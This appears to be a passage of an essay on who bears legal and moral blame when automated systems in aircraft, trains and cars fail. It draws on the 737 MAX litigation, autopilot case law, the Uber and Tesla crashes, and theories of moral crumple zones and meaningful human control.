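Boeing at first suggested the pilots were partly responsible for the two 737 MAX crashes. In April 2019, its chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, said crews had not completely followed procedures in some cases. In November 2021, Boeing dropped that argument in the American lawsuits over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and accepted sole liability for compensating the families. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and can greatly exceed the loss.

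After that, juries only had to decide how much each family should receive. In the first trial, in November 2025, a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Boeing has settled most of the other claims from both crashes, usually on confidential terms. The civil cases have therefore not resolved the investigators' disagreement about whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft.

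In the American criminal case, the Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, the system that pushed the nose down. Because of the deception, pilots' manuals and training left the system out. Under an agreement that postponed the prosecution, Boeing had to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was more than 900 times the fine that the French court imposed on Airbus.

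Prosecutors also charged one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His lawyers said the government was making him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

The ruling that deals most directly with the pilots came that October. Families sought the rights that American law gives crime victims. The government argued that a fraud on the FAA had not directly killed anyone, but Judge Reed O'Connor sided with the families. He reasoned that without the fraud, the FAA would have required more training, and the pilots would have known how to respond to MCAS. On this view, their failure to save the aircraft was a consequence of Boeing's crime. The Paris Court of Appeal later reasoned similarly, but O'Connor was deciding only who counted as a victim, which requires less certainty than a manslaughter conviction.

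The prosecution never went to trial. In 2024, the government decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in further payments and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed for public safety. Families then asked a federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal.

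Boeing's shareholders received a more fully reasoned court decision than most of the families did. In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed them to pursue a claim that the company's directors had failed to set up proper oversight of aircraft safety. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

### A pilot's duty while the autopilot flies

American courts had considered pilots' responsibility for an autopilot long before these cases. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio considered a mid-air collision involving an Army aircraft flying on autopilot, or "robot control". The court ruled that the aircraft's crew still had an unavoidable duty to keep "a proper and constant lookout".

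Later courts had to decide how badly a crew had failed in that duty. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed far into Soviet airspace on autopilot, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing 269 people. The treaty then in force limited what the airline owed each family unless its staff had committed "wilful misconduct". The families argued that the crew knew the navigation system was programmed wrongly and carried on anyway. A jury in Washington agreed in 1989 and awarded $50 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the finding of misconduct in 1991 but struck out the punitive damages.

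The flight recorders became available only after that ruling. In 1993, international investigators concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a compass heading, or had engaged the navigation system too late, and had not noticed the error for more than five hours. Such mode confusion and poor monitoring would have been much harder to call wilful, so the verdict may have punished the airline for a decision its crew never made.

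The 1995 crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, led to one of the few verdicts that divided responsibility between a crew and the makers of their equipment. A pilot entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the flight management computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards it. The crew noticed too late, and the Boeing 757 hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

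In 1997, a federal judge ruled that the crew had committed wilful misconduct by continuing to descend while off course. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1999 because a jury could find that the pilots did not realise how much danger they were in. American Airlines, which had been paying the families, then sought a contribution from its suppliers. In 2000, a jury assigned 75% of the fault to the airline, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation database, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the computer.

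The verdict supports both sides of the argument about missed overrides. The jury reduced the suppliers' share of the liability because it thought the pilots should have caught the mistake, but it still made the suppliers pay for a design that led the pilots into it.

Product claims can also fail because the plaintiffs don't prove that the autopilot was at fault. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier Services* (2007), relatives of people killed when a military transport aircraft crashed in Georgia blamed the aircraft's autopilot. There was evidence that the way the aircraft was loaded could explain the crash, and a federal appeals court ruled against the relatives.

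Japanese prosecutors have charged a pilot for overriding the autopilot, which the other crews did not do. In 1997, a Japan Airlines MD-11 pitched violently while descending towards Nagoya, and a flight attendant later died of her injuries. Prosecutors said the captain caused the pitching by pulling on the control column while the autopilot was engaged, until the autopilot disconnected. A court acquitted him of professional negligence in 2004, and a higher court upheld the acquittal in 2007. A conviction would have given pilots a reason to hesitate before overriding an autopilot they distrusted.

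### Little guidance from the railways

The Fort Totten collision, in which Washington's signalling failed to detect a stopped train, led to lawsuits against WMATA and companies that had worked on the signalling. The families settled their claims on largely confidential terms. No court decided how much of the blame belonged to the maintenance of the track equipment, its design, or the operator, who had a few seconds to brake. The NTSB's report could not settle that question in court because it was not admissible as evidence.

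Japan's best-known railway prosecution followed a derailment on a curve that had no equipment to override the driver and slow the train. In April 2005, a driver took the curve, at Amagasaki, at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70, and the derailment killed the driver and 106 passengers. Japanese law did not allow prosecutors to charge the railway itself with negligent killing, so the case was against four former presidents of JR West. Courts acquitted all four because they were not satisfied that the executives could have foreseen an accident at that particular curve. The Supreme Court made the last acquittals final in 2017.

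In France, prosecutors could have charged the company without having to show what any one president had in mind about one curve. The result might still have been the same, because they would have had to prove negligence and a causal link that was certain.

### Two road cases

Courts have dealt more directly with people supervising machine-learning systems on the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to intervene, but investigators found that she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

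Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury considered whether anyone could reasonably be expected to keep watching a car that usually drove itself.

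In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot had gone through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that pressing the pedal had overridden the car's automatic speed control. The claimants argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

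The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a comparable finding of a defect would have made Tesla liable for the full loss, because the driver's fault would not have reduced what it owed the victims. However, European courts rarely award punitive damages, which made up most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay.

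### Whether blame is moving from crews to companies

The French convictions are the best evidence that blame is moving to companies. The courts treated the crews' failures as something the airlines, and in one case the manufacturer, should have prevented. Boeing's decision to accept sole liability also suggests this, although a company may give up an argument to avoid alienating a jury or having to pay punitive damages.

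France introduced general criminal liability for companies only in 1994, which explains part of the French pattern. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had probably entered a descent angle while the autopilot was set to read it as a much steeper rate of descent. Because the crash happened before the law changed, prosecutors could charge only individuals, among them a former Airbus executive. With the same evidence today, they could charge the airline and the manufacturer. A court in Colmar acquitted all six defendants in 2006, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2008.

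Who can be prosecuted also depends on who survives. The pilots of Air France 447, Air Algérie 5017 and both 737 MAX aircraft all died, so the only possible defendants were companies and their staff. Prosecutors may act differently when a captain survives. In 2007, the captain of Garuda Indonesia flight 200 approached Yogyakarta much too fast and continued despite repeated automatic warnings and his co-pilot's call to abandon the landing. The aircraft ran off the runway and 21 people died. An Indonesian court sentenced the captain to two years in prison in 2009, and a higher court quashed the conviction later that year. Vasquez, who also survived, was the only person prosecuted over the Tempe crash.

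In 2004, a man whose family had died in the Überlingen collision killed the air traffic controller, who would probably have been a defendant. In 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four other employees of Skyguide, the controller's employer, of negligent homicide and acquitted four more. Three of those convicted were managers who had allowed one controller to work alone at night, and they received suspended prison sentences. The court therefore held individuals responsible, including managers above the controller.

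These cases are few and span more than 75 years and several legal systems, and the two recent French convictions came from courts in the same city within about four months. Convictions may also be overturned on appeal. A French court convicted Continental Airlines in 2010 over the 2000 Concorde crash, because a metal strip that fell off one of its aircraft had damaged the Concorde's tyre. An appeal court cleared the airline of the crime in 2012.

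Settlements also skew the published judgments. Companies have most reason to settle when they expect to lose or when a trial would expose embarrassing documents, so many of the cases in which a manufacturer was most clearly at fault never reach judgment. Insurers and lawyers know what those settlements cost, but pilots, drivers and designers cannot learn from them what a court would have expected of a person with four seconds to act.

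## Whether it is fair to blame the person who did not override

A court can make an airline pay without deciding that anyone behaved badly. Blaming someone goes further, because it means that person should have acted differently. A pilot who let a faulty autothrottle run may deserve blame, or may only have happened to be at the controls when it failed.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest person, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the technology. Elish, an anthropologist, says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

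Elish's aviation example is Air France 447. Investigators found problems with the equipment and training as well as errors by the crew, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. She contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about Airbus's first fly-by-wire airliner, in which an expert promised it would protect people from "any dumb moves by the pilot". She also argues that the approval rules push blame towards the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if it disconnects as designed and the pilots cannot cope, only the pilots can have failed under these rules.

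The argument about approval rules has held up better than the example of flight 447. The autopilot on that flight returned control to the pilots, so nobody failed to override it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists the crash as a moral crumple zone, but a French appeal court has since blamed the companies rather than the pilots.

Elish limits her claim to public perceptions, mostly American ones, and gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer, not the technicians, took the blame. The harm emerged slowly, so inquiries had already found the software error by the time the press reported the overdoses. Operators are probably most exposed to blame in the first days after a sudden, public accident.

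The Uber crash in Tempe fits her idea more closely. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Yet the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some blame. The phrase "moral crumple zone" can obscure this, because a person can be blamed too much and still be partly at fault.

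### What a captain agrees to

The usual reply to Elish is that professionals accept responsibility along with authority and pay. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, defend a version of this reply for future military robots that choose their own goals. They suggest that a senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting blame in advance for whatever the robots do. They compare this person to a ship's captain, who answers for the officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that the arrangement works like scapegoating, but argue that free and informed consent makes it fair. In their view, nobody should deploy the robots unless someone is willing to sign.

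An airline captain has less choice about accepting that bargain than the president or general Champagne and Tonkens had in mind, who can refuse to use the machines at all. A captain can refuse an aircraft with a known fault, but has no say in how Boeing connects an autothrottle to an altimeter. The Lion Air crew could not have given informed consent to the risks of a system their manuals left out. If anyone should sign a blank cheque, it should be the executives who buy the aircraft and decide how much training to pay for. A metro driver has even less reason to sign than a captain, because the driver has less authority.

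Pilots' associations accept responsibility, but on conditions. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* says pilots have a "unique moral responsibility" as caretakers of safety. ECA and IFALPA add that as long as people are accountable for decisions made with AI, they must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. This condition also protects pilots' jobs, but it is fair, because paying pilots to take responsibility does not help them detect a hidden fault.

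### Machines that nobody fully understands

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between actions. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator that control because it describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

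A machine that keeps learning in service breaks this arrangement, because its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither of them supplied. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and such a system is bound to make mistakes. In his view, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not settle who is responsible for one that failed.

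So far, his argument hardly applies to certified trains and aircraft, because their software does not keep learning in service. The developers of a frozen neural network know that it will sometimes be wrong, and they know the conditions in which they tested it. The company that puts it into service and the regulator that approves it can answer for those decisions.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate question, because there may be no safer kind to sell. In transport there is usually an alternative, either the conventional system or the crew already doing the job.

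He also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability as the same thing, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since passengers' compensation seldom depends on blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a later account, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that distinguishes having no one to blame from having no one who can explain the failure or who was in a position to prevent it. Passengers are most at risk when no one is in a position to prevent a failure, and punishing a driver afterwards does not help with that.

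### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the kind of control that would keep people responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to change anything. They set two conditions for control to be meaningful.

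- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them, and would still do so if the facts were different. An image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them failed this condition, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

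The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

On a GoA2 train, automatic train operation (ATO) responds to speed limits and the timetable, but not to a child on the track. The driver has to respond to the child, so the train meets the tracking condition only while the driver is watching and can stop in time. Drivers can understand what the emergency brake does, but they cannot see a fault inside the signalling. At Fort Totten, the technicians did not know about the test that would have found the fault. Responsibility for that traces back to WMATA's managers, who could have made sure the technicians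 knew.

On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, tracking failed because the autothrottle responded to a false height reading instead of the speed the crew had chosen. Tracing failed too, much as it does in the weapons example. Boeing knew about the fault but left pilots to deal with it, and they were responsible for the flight without knowing what the altimeter controlled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say pilots should check beforehand, as far as they can, that the aircraft will let them do their duty, and that designers must make that check possible. Boeing's manuals did not.

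Nobody aboard a GoA4 train can override it, but the railway can still meet both the tracking and tracing conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say engineers can satisfy tracking by changing the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. Fences and platform doors serve the same purpose on a metro. Tracing leads to the designers and to the managers who staff the control room. It can fail there too, as it did when the designers of the Yokohama train misjudged the effect of a lost signal. Even so, a well-designed GoA4 line may be under better human control than a GoA2 line whose driver has stopped paying attention.

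The theory leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, so it is more useful for locating a failure of control than for deciding how much blame anyone deserves. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also lets tracing end at an institution instead of a person, which suits courts that convict companies. But a company cannot notice a fault unless noticing it is somebody's job, which is a good reason to keep the original requirement that tracing end at a person.

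### Four conditions for fair blame

These arguments suggest four conditions for blaming someone who did not override: the person could have known that something was wrong, had time to act, had working controls, and had training for that kind of problem. Each condition can be partly met. The table applies them to the crew of flight 1951, who left the autothrottle on as the aircraft's speed fell.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
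|---|---|---|
| Could know | The cockpit displays showed the falling speed, but the manuals did not explain the cause | For the speed, yes; for the cause, no |
| Had time | 24 seconds before the stall warning, then about five more | Barely |
| Had working controls | The throttles moved, but the autothrottle pulled them back until a pilot disconnected it | Mostly |
| Had training | Pilots learn to monitor speed, but the rules did not require regular practice in stall recovery | Partly |

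It is fair to criticise the crew for not watching the speed, because they could see that the aircraft was too slow without knowing the cause, but it would be unfair to blame them for not working out what the altimeter was doing. The captain deserves more of that criticism than the first officer, who was new to the airline and reacted to the stall warning almost at once. Boeing deserves more blame than either pilot, because it had reviewed the fault in 2004 without the time pressure of finishing a checklist before landing.

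An earlier choice can also make someone responsible for being unable to act later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who cannot react in time but chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a late reaction could not fully excuse the safety driver in Tempe. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* suggests that pilots may be responsible for handing control to an autopilot they know makes mistakes in those circumstances. The crew who landed the Turkish aircraft at Damascus the day before the crash came close to doing this when they switched the autothrottle back on after it had malfunctioned.

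People do not always apply such conditions when they assign blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated. But participants assigned some responsibility even to occupants of fully automated vehicles, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

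Taking choices away from an operator does not necessarily shift responsibility to the developer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one actions. Participants with one option held the developer no more responsible than those with six did.

### The duty to leave a system alone

A person can also do harm by overriding. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. According to Elish, the control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators do not meet the first condition for fair blame, even though their override made the accident much worse.

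Whether to trust a system depends on its record as well as on what the person can see. Suppose, with invented figures, that collision-avoidance commands are right 999 times in 1,000, and that pilots feel sure a command is wrong for 90% of wrong commands and 2% of right ones. In 1,000 commands, they would feel sure that about 21 were wrong, but only about one would be, so a pilot who acted on the feeling would be mistaken about 96% of the time. If disobeying a right command is as dangerous as obeying a wrong one, the pilot should obey, and does not deserve blame if the command turns out to be wrong.

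The same 4% doubt would justify an emergency stop on most trains, where a mistaken stop does little harm. The duty to leave automation alone is therefore much stronger in the air, but even there it has exceptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a pilot may overrule the collision-avoidance system when the other aircraft is obviously not following its instructions. This exception would have covered the 757 crew at Überlingen, if they had realised in time that the Tupolev was also descending.

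Operators may expect blame whatever they do. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Employers can reduce this problem by saying in advance which response they expect, as aviation regulators have for collision warnings. The King Air crew who left emergency autoland on had no such protection, because they were using it outside its approved limits.

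### When the override costs lives

Under the override model, automation can become safer alone than with a person who can override it, once its dangerous errors are rare enough. The argument for removing the override would then be that mistaken takeovers would kill more people than a pilot would rescue, and both groups have the same claim to protection. People can also abuse their control. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain in France, killing all 150 people aboard.

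Accountability is a poor reason to keep an override that causes more deaths than it prevents. Passengers would die so that someone could be blamed, and the pilot would be deliberately made a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The law can make the airline pay compensation, and the airline can name an executive who answers for the system. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes a similar dilemma for cars. Full automation weakens people's moral control, while partial automation restores direct control but is somewhat less safe, and that control may still not be the kind that makes a driver responsible.

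Consent is a better reason to keep a person aboard, at least for a while. A passenger may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to travel with someone who shares the danger. But that preference also affects other passengers and people on the ground, who may not agree with it. Airlines could offer flights with and without pilots and publish the accident record of each, although people on the ground would still have no choice. Most metro lines cannot offer both, so a public authority has to decide for everyone.

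Rare catastrophes are the hardest part of the question because they cast doubt on whether the automation is safer. Suppose that removing the pilots from a fleet saves four lives in an ordinary year but exposes the fleet to a hidden software fault that would kill 1,000 people and that pilots could have contained. If the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year, the expected loss is one life a year, so removing the pilots still saves three. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is ten lives a year, so removing the pilots causes six more deaths than it prevents.

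The break-even chance of such an event is 1 in 250 per year. The fleet would have to fly for about 750 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance was lower, so ordinary accident figures cannot settle the question. Regulators would need good evidence about the design itself, such as whether a separate system with different software would catch the fault. They would probably ground the fleet before 1,000 people had died, but the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded that fleet.

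This conflict hardly arises on trains whose only override is an emergency stop. For aircraft, keeping pilots until that evidence exists is reasonable, partly because an airline that had stopped training them could not quickly bring them back. But if the ordinary figures are right, waiting causes four extra deaths a year, so regulators who insist on it should say what evidence would change their minds. They should also accept that if a pilot is kept aboard in case of a fault nobody can describe, the pilot does not deserve blame for failing to recognise it.
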